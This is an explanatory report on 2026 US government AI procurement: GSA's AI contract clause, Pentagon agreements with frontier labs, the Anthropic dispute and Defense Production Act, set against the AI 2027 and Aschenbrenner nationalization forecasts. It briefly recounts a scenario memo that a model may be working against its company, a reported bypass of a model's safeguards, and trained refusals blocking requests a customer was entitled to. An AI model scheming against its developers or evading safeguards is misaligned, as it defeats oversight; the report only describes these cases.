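GSA released its first draft of a standard AI clause on March 6, a week after Trump's ban on Anthropic. It had planned to add the clause to its purchasing schedule quickly, but postponed the change and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given agencies an "irrevocable" license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies" and overridden any conflicting company terms. Anthropic could not have kept its two exceptions under this clause, even in a sale to an agency that does no weapons or intelligence work.

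The ban on refusals did not require suppliers to retrain a model or change its weights. Models learn many of their refusals in training, and these are stored in the weights. A supplier would have had to drop its usage policy and switch off separate filters that enforced it, but could apparently have left the trained refusals in place. The model could then still have refused requests that the agency had a contractual right to have answered.

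ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) expressed "grave concern" about the license. Industry also objected, and in June GSA published a revised draft for comment.

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft limited the license to the work defined in the contract or order and to the product's commercially available features. Under that version, a company's ban on weapons design would not conflict with an agency's order for a chatbot that drafts letters. GSA also replaced a ban on all foreign AI components with a duty to "maximize" use of American models and protected suppliers from having to disclose model weights or trade secrets.

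The Professional Services Council (PSC), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but asked for clearer scope and more time (PSC, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the clause's "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

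#### What is in force

GSA issued the final clause around the end of September, effective October 19. It used a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulations before it completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts. The clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is an important feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA planned to add it to the purchasing schedule on November 6.

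The clause still overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, so its effect on a usage policy depends on what the agency has ordered and whether the policy interferes with it.

GSA largely removed the contested language about ideology. The March draft had required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas". Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that put accuracy and objectivity first and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend use "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. A lab could therefore meet its written duties and still lose access to an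 agency because officials disliked its test results.

Suppliers have seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes a model more biased, less truthful or less capable, or that weakens its safeguards. They have 72 hours to report a serious violation of the clause. If the government terminates an order for cause, the supplier is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

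The data rules protect agencies more clearly than the rules on behavior. The March draft banned suppliers from training models on government data, and the June version kept that ban. The final clause lets hosting and support companies see government data only as far as their work requires. It also defines "government usage context", which covers records that could reveal an agency's priorities or methods. For example, a sudden rise in late-night use by one office might reveal something about its work even if nobody can read the prompts.

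These duties also apply to subcontractors that handle the data. Agencies often buy a lab's models through a reseller, so the company that signs the contract may not be the one that runs the model. The reseller remains responsible for complying with the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet the subcontractors that supply the AI.

Suppliers reacted to the final text with some relief, but they still had concerns about applying it, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*.

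### Who controls what

Only GSA wrote its terms in public. OpenAI published selected parts of its contract, and Google's terms are known from a leak. In the table, "not public" means that neither the company nor the government has released the relevant wording.

| | OpenAI, classified | Google, classified | xAI, classified | GSA clause, civilian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on permitted use? | The Pentagon, within the law and the published limits on surveillance and weapons | The Pentagon, within the law; Google reportedly has no veto | The Pentagon, under "lawful operational use"; any other limits not public | The agency, within the scope of its order under the June draft; the final clause overrides conflicting company terms |
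| Who can switch the model off? | OpenAI can terminate after a violation; rules for an immediate shutdown not public | Not public | Not public | The government can suspend use at any time |
| Who sees the logs? | OpenAI's systems check use; who may read the records is not public | Not public | Not public | The government; under the March draft, suppliers had to log any human access and show it to the agency |
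| What happens in a disagreement? | OpenAI can terminate if the government breaks the terms; procedure not public | Google cannot block lawful operations; procedure not public | Not public | The government can suspend use or terminate for cause, with removal costs capped |

For the military agreements, the last row matters most when the two sides disagree about whether a use is lawful. OpenAI's published passage does not name a judge, an arbitrator or a procedure for settling this. The Pentagon's lawyers will usually decide first, and a lab that disagrees will have to persuade them, sue or try to leave the agreement.

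OpenAI's right to terminate the contract would not help much in a fast-moving operation. The company would first have to learn what the Pentagon was doing, conclude that this broke the contract, and accept the risk of being treated as Anthropic was. In March, the Pentagon planned a working group of labs, cloud companies and its own officials to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. The labs could raise general concerns there, but OpenAI did not describe the group as having power to stop a particular use.

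## The contracts compared with the nationalization that scenarios expected

By December 2026, the government was a customer of the frontier labs but had not taken over any of them. Two well-known forecasts of advanced AI had predicted much tighter government control, and in both, that control could begin with contracts. Most of the tightening was predicted for 2027 or 2028, so events so far can test only the early steps of the forecasts.

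### The contract in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research and then builds systems far more capable than people. It appeared in April 2025, two months before OpenAI's first Pentagon agreement began. In the scenario, the Department of Defense "quietly begins contracting OpenBrain directly for cyber, data analysis, and R&D" in late 2026, but slow procurement holds back the work.

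A footnote in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* specified an other transaction agreement with a high-priority rating, which the company in the scenario announces but does not emphasize. AI Futures Project wrote that it was "not at all confident" in this detail and had chosen it to be concrete. The type of agreement was correct, but the real one came more than a year earlier than in the scenario. In the current web version, the Pentagon is "scaling up" its contracting in late 2026 instead of starting it, which fits the real sequence better.

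The government in the story then tightens its control, mostly by changing this contract:

- In February 2027, OpenBrain shows officials a model whose copies can find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can respond. The President receives a memo with options up to full nationalization. His advisers from the tech industry warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds security requirements to the contract.
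- China steals the model anyway, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.
- By May, the contract requires a security clearance for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety.
- In October, after a leaked memo warns that a newer model may be working against the company, officials expand the contract to create an Oversight Committee. Company leaders and government employees now manage OpenBrain together.

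The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. At that point the government helps run the company without owning it.

In one of the story's two endings, the committee slows development down, and the President shuts down the AI projects of five rival companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues called this "soft nationalization". It works because the rivals' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they get positions in the merged project.

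The Pentagon's real agreements have also changed since 2025, but the public changes mostly concern what the military may do with a model, rather than who may work on the models and who runs the company, as in the story. OpenAI and Anthropic employ some staff with security clearances to support government work, which is far from requiring every researcher to have one. The nearest real counterpart to the Oversight Committee is the working group on new AI capabilities that the Pentagon planned in March 2026, and nothing published about it suggests it could overrule a lab's management.

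### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more certain that the government would take charge. Part IV of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), "The Project", predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. He expected the leading labs to merge, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

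His argument starts from the military value of AI much smarter than people. He thought that if such AI would decide wars, the government would not let a company's chief executive command it, just as it would not let one control nuclear weapons. He also doubted that a startup could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing such a model, or that competing companies would slow down when safety required it.

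Aschenbrenner left the legal form open. The military might employ the researchers directly, but he expected "a more suave orchestration". The labs might work with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies "via defense contracting or similar". He expected the labs to join more or less voluntarily, much as they made safety commitments to the White House in 2023.

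Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls this proposal "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history". That description is fair if nationalization includes direct government command, but less apt if it means ownership, because investors in a joint venture or contract could keep their shares while the government made the important decisions. Aschenbrenner pointed out that his plan would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. Private companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

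The small sums in the Pentagon's 2025 agreements are weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast. He recalled that after Einstein's 1939 letter to the President about the atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. The full bomb program began in late 1941. A government can therefore spend little on a technology shortly before it spends a great deal. But it also spends little on technologies it never intends to take over, so the sums don't support the forecast either.

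A more telling difference is that the government had several capable suppliers. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and Aschenbrenner expected the labs to become one project. In reality, the Pentagon could respond to Anthropic's refusal by moving its work to other labs, which gave the government less reason to take over any of them.

### Control by degrees

Many writers use "soft nationalization" more broadly than Kokotajlo and colleagues did. They mean that the state gradually gains control over a company's work through rules, contracts and pressure, while the company stays privately owned. A mid-2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, argues that this is "already underway" in the United States.

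The analysis divides the process into three stages. The government first learns what the labs are doing through reports, tests and information about large computing clusters. It then gains a say over some training runs and releases. Finally, it brings the labs into its own operations through classified development, military purchasing and priority access to hardware. The analysis treats an outright takeover as an option in a crisis or if these measures fail.

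The Pentagon's contracts belong mainly to the last of these stages, and came before the government had settled rules for the earlier ones. An executive order in June 2026 rejected a licensing system and created only a voluntary process in which labs give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. By then, Claude was already in use on classified networks.

The government also temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, without relying on a purchase. It acted because officials believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review considers the episode important because nobody had clearly established who could decide whether a frontier model should be released. The restriction is closer to what the scenarios expected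 than the contract dispute was, since a worrying capability prompted the government to act.

The Cairo Review expects the labs to end up resembling the defense industry, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. That is plausible, but a claim of "soft nationalization" is hard to disprove when the term can cover both a voluntary safety test and a forced sale of data centers. A stricter test is whether the government can make a lab do something it has refused to do, which the Pentagon threatened to try in February 2026.

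### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War. Presidents of both parties have since used it so widely that Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains its main powers over AI companies in Rozenshtein (2026), *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*:

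- **Priority.** The President can require a company to fill a defense order before its other orders. The government uses this power regularly, including for software. An AI lab would have to serve the Pentagon first, but with the same product that everyone else gets. The rating on OpenBrain's contract in *AI 2027* is of this kind.
- **Compelled contracts and allocation.** The President can make a company accept a contract, and can direct where materials, services and facilities go and on what conditions. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War. It also used these powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but they remain largely untested in court.
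- **Information.** The government can demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests, an order that his successor's administration has since rescinded.

The power over allocation could have large effects in a crisis. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government might use it to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. The labs would still exist as companies, but they could no longer compete with the government's project.

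The Act was due to expire at the end of September 2026 unless Congress extended it again. On October 8, the administration announced up to $150 million under the Act for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). That money comes from a separate part of the law, so the announcement does not show whether the powers to compel companies were still in force.

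#### The threat against Anthropic

Hegseth raised the Act at his February 24 meeting with Amodei. Officials threatened to invoke it to keep using Anthropic's software without the company's consent, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Rozenshtein argued the next day that the legality of such an order would depend on which of two things the Pentagon demanded.

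The government could have demanded the existing model without Anthropic's contractual limits. It would say this is the same product on different terms, and that the Act lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would say its limits are part of the service, and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the Act's broad wording arguably favored the government, but he cited another legal analyst, Charlie Bullock, who did not consider either side's case "a slam dunk".

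The Pentagon could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove refusals it had learned. That would have been much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, has argued that if Congress wanted to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly in the law. Some federal agencies read the Act more broadly. But the regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

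The government could also have argued from the Act's text that it covered retraining, because the Act defines services to include developing critical technology. Rozenshtein doubted that courts would accept this easily. The Supreme Court has become skeptical of officials who claim vast powers from ambiguous laws, and recently struck down most of the administration's emergency tariffs on that ground. He also compared the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused such a request, although the FBI relied on a weaker law than the Defense Production Act.

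Forcing a company to retrain its model could also violate the First Amendment, if the company's choices about how the model behaves are like an editor's choices about what to publish. The Supreme Court has accepted that some algorithmic decisions are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this protection extends, and nobody knows how they would treat a language model.

Anthropic could not safely have ignored an order while courts considered these questions, because the Act carries criminal penalties. Rozenshtein thought the company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to block the order. The legal uncertainty could therefore have helped the Pentagon, since a company might compromise to avoid that risk.

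The threat did not work on Anthropic. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped it in favor of the supply-chain designation. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two measures were hard to reconcile. An order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national defense, while the designation treated it as a danger. Senator Warren said that Congress had not passed the Act to provide "tools to extort American companies". In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), she and Senator Andy Kim warned that using the Act this way would destroy its bipartisan support.

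Because the Pentagon never issued the order, no court has decided whether the Act can compel a lab to change its terms or its model.

### How much control the contracts provide

Nationalization would give the state several kinds of control at once. The contracts provide some of them in part and others not at all.

| Lever | If the state nationalized a lab | Under the contracts, to December 2026 |
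|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The state owns the company or commands it directly | The labs stay in private hands |
| Share of revenue | The state controls the lab's income | The state pays the labs as a customer |
| Permitted uses | The state decides for every user | The Pentagon largely decides for its own use |
| Direction of research | The state chooses what the lab builds | The state pays for prototypes and adapted versions |
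| Weights and computing power | The state controls both | The Pentagon runs models on cleared systems; no public term hands over a closed model's weights or a lab's data centers |
| Exclusivity | The state can reserve the lab's work for itself | The labs sell to other customers, and the Pentagon buys from several suppliers |
| Right to leave | The lab has none | A lab can refuse new terms but risks exclusion |

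#### Ownership and revenue

The purchases are far smaller than what ownership would cost. Anthropic was worth $380 billion when the Pentagon threatened it, according to Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). A one percent stake would therefore have cost $3.8 billion, or 19 times the ceiling on the company's Pentagon agreement. None of the published terms give the government shares in a lab or a percentage of its sales.

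The government might still acquire shares in another way. In June 2026, President Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading labs, according to the Cairo Review, and his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Stakes in the labs would give the government a financial interest in companies it also buys from and may regulate.

Others have proposed public ownership for reasons unrelated to defense. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that public ownership could align the models with democratic values instead of corporate profits. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, objects that if the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. Public ownership would be a much larger step than anything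 in the contracts.

#### Permitted uses

The contracts most resemble nationalization in their terms on permitted uses. In July 2025, the labs' own policies still governed what the Pentagon could do with their models. By May 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company had accepted lawful use as the basic standard for classified work, though OpenAI kept specific limits and its own safety controls.

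This authority covers only the government's own use. A Pentagon contract for Gemini does not let officials decide whether a hospital or a foreign bank may use it too. The owner of a lab could decide that, and could also keep a new model from the public. The restriction on Fable 5 was temporary, but it was a broader form of control than the usual contract term because it affected a public release.

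#### Direction of research

In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using its most advanced model for research. No published contract gives officials such a vote at a real lab. The closest reported term requires Google to adjust its safety settings on request, but it concerns how an existing model behaves for one customer.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, doubts that the government could direct research by force without damaging it. A lab differs from a steel mill, jhallard argues, because nobody has a reliable recipe for the next model. A small number of researchers hold much of the necessary knowledge, and many of them are already rich and could join a competitor at any time.

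The essay imagines a conflict between the government and an AI lab. The government first obtains an existing model without its contractual limits, but within a few months better ones are available. It then obtains the newest model and finds that refusals learned in training block some of its requests. After a legal fight, it makes the lab remove them. Senior safety researchers leave, the remaining staff work more slowly, and investors become reluctant to fund the lab's enormous computing bills. The government has to rescue the lab and gains seats on its board, but by then the lab has fallen behind.

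The early steps in the essay resemble what happened to Anthropic, but the later ones are speculation. Anthropic's revenue reportedly kept growing during its fight with the government, so political conflict alone need not ruin a lab. In the essay, the decline begins with forced retraining. The government never forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, so we don't know how its researchers would have reacted.

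#### Weights and computing power

A copy of Claude on a classified network lets the Pentagon securely use one version of the model, but doesn't give it control of the weights or the means to build the next version. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since the Pentagon can retrain them itself if it has the people and computing power.

The contracts also don't move computing power from one lab to another. In *AI 2027*, officials plan to raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50% by taking data centers from its rivals. The US government has done nothing like this. For now, its influence over computing power comes more from the labs' need for help with chips, electricity and building permits. The Cairo Review lists this need among the reasons the labs want good relations with Washington.

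#### Exclusivity and the right to leave

Aschenbrenner expected one national project to gather the leading labs' researchers and computers, and something similar happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The Pentagon has instead worked with several companies, putting three labs' models on GenAI.mil and signing eight companies for classified networks. The labs are also free to sell elsewhere. The government came closest to demanding exclusivity when Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, but a court later blocked the order.

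Anthropic's case also shows how free a lab is to leave a government contract. The company refused the new terms, kept its shareholders and other customers, and went on developing its models. A nationalized lab could have done none of this. But Anthropic's refusal lost it the Pentagon's business and drew threats from the President. A supplier that expects such a response may accept terms it would otherwise reject.

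### Contracts as a softer route to state control

The Cairo Review makes the clearest case that the government is gaining control of the labs without buying them. Aschenbrenner's forecast also allows for this, since he thought defense contracting could be enough to create the national project he predicted.

In less than a year, the Pentagon went from accepting the labs' usage policies to requiring that it could use their models for anything lawful, without owning any shares in the labs. An agreement flexible enough to start a small project can also be used to make much larger demands later. Google's classified deal reportedly amended its 2025 prototype agreement, much as officials in *AI 2027* turn an ordinary research contract into the legal basis for an Oversight Committee.

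Pham's *The Government’s Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* cites a Politico report that some people in the industry worried about a "partial nationalization", in which companies that want federal contracts must let the government decide how their products work. Altman, however, called a "close partnership" between governments and AI companies "super important", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

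The government's control has not grown steadily or reached very far into the companies. GSA narrowed the license in its civilian clause after suppliers objected, and OpenAI obtained extra limits on surveillance several days after its first announcement. The Pentagon mostly gained freedom in using products it had bought. If contracts were becoming a way to run the labs, later agreements should give officials some authority over training, staff or releases to other customers, but the published terms give them none.

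Bills from late 2026 would instead use regulation to give the government a role inside the labs. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three proposals would let the government evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, and one would place government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three is law yet.

### Contracts as ordinary purchases

Google came close to stating the opposite view when it defended its classified deal by saying that it was providing its commercial models on industry-standard terms. In this view, the Pentagon buys AI much as it buys cloud storage, and the Pentagon's size and security needs explain the unusual conditions.

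Much of the record is consistent with ordinary government purchasing. The payments are small, the labs sell similar models to other customers, and civilian agencies can stop using ChatGPT or Claude without owing anything further. The companies also wanted the business. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) presents the technology industry as having remade defense contracting and opened up the Pentagon's budget, which doesn't suggest that the government forced companies to work for it. Even the all-lawful-uses term can be an ordinary demand, because large customers often insist on their own terms and go elsewhere if a supplier refuses.

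The Pentagon's conduct toward Anthropic is the main problem for the view that the government acted as an ordinary customer. The contract itself may have been ordinary, but the Pentagon also had government powers. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms cannot threaten to take the product anyway or forbid other companies to deal with the supplier. Fortune's AI editor, quoted by Slashdot, speculated that using the Defense Production Act would have been "a sort of soft nationalization of Anthropic's production pipeline".

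The comparison also depends on the kind of ordinary purchase. Selling office software ties a company to the government fairly loosely, while selling bombers can tie it to the military for decades, and Aschenbrenner used that relationship as a model for his national project. The labs are still much closer to software suppliers, because most of their customers are outside government and the military uses products they would have developed anyway. The custom models for national security are a partial exception, and would matter more if they became a large part of a lab's work.

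### Contracts as a source of dependence and coercion

A more worrying possibility is that the contracts create the conditions for the government to coerce the labs later, even if they don't give it control now. The Cairo Review lists military dependence among the events that could push Washington toward much stronger control. It argues that if frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics, the state will demand guaranteed access and the power to override a company's decisions.

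The Anthropic dispute partly followed this pattern. The Pentagon threatened the lab whose models it had used most extensively in classified work. If the Pentagon had never adopted Claude, it would have had little reason to force Anthropic to supply it.

Pressure on one company can also influence rival labs, even those that do not depend on federal revenue. Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy expert at the Cato Institute, warned that blacklisting Anthropic would "signal to numerous other companies what the government is willing to do".

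Selling to the government voluntarily may also weaken a lab's legal case against a later order. Under the usual reading of the regulations, a company can refuse a priority order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could therefore argue that it had never offered Claude without its two exceptions. A lab that has already sold its model for all lawful uses would find it harder to argue that it doesn't supply such a product. A company that adjusts its safety filters at the Pentagon's request might likewise struggle to claim that further adjustments are a service it doesn't provide. No court has considered these arguments.

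There are two good reasons for doubt. First, the powers to coerce come from laws that do not require an existing contract. The President can use the Defense Production Act against any company he finds capable of doing the work, even a lab that has avoided the Pentagon entirely. Second, the threat of the Act failed in the one real test. Having several suppliers reduced the department's need to force any one of them to cooperate.

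That protection would disappear if one lab had something that the others could not match. Anthropic's Mythos is the best example so far. According to the Cairo Review, reports in June 2026 suggested that the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The government's need for the model helped Anthropic. The government might respond differently if it depended on such a model during a war and the company refused a particular use. It would have no substitute, and much more reason to issue the order that it only threatened in February.
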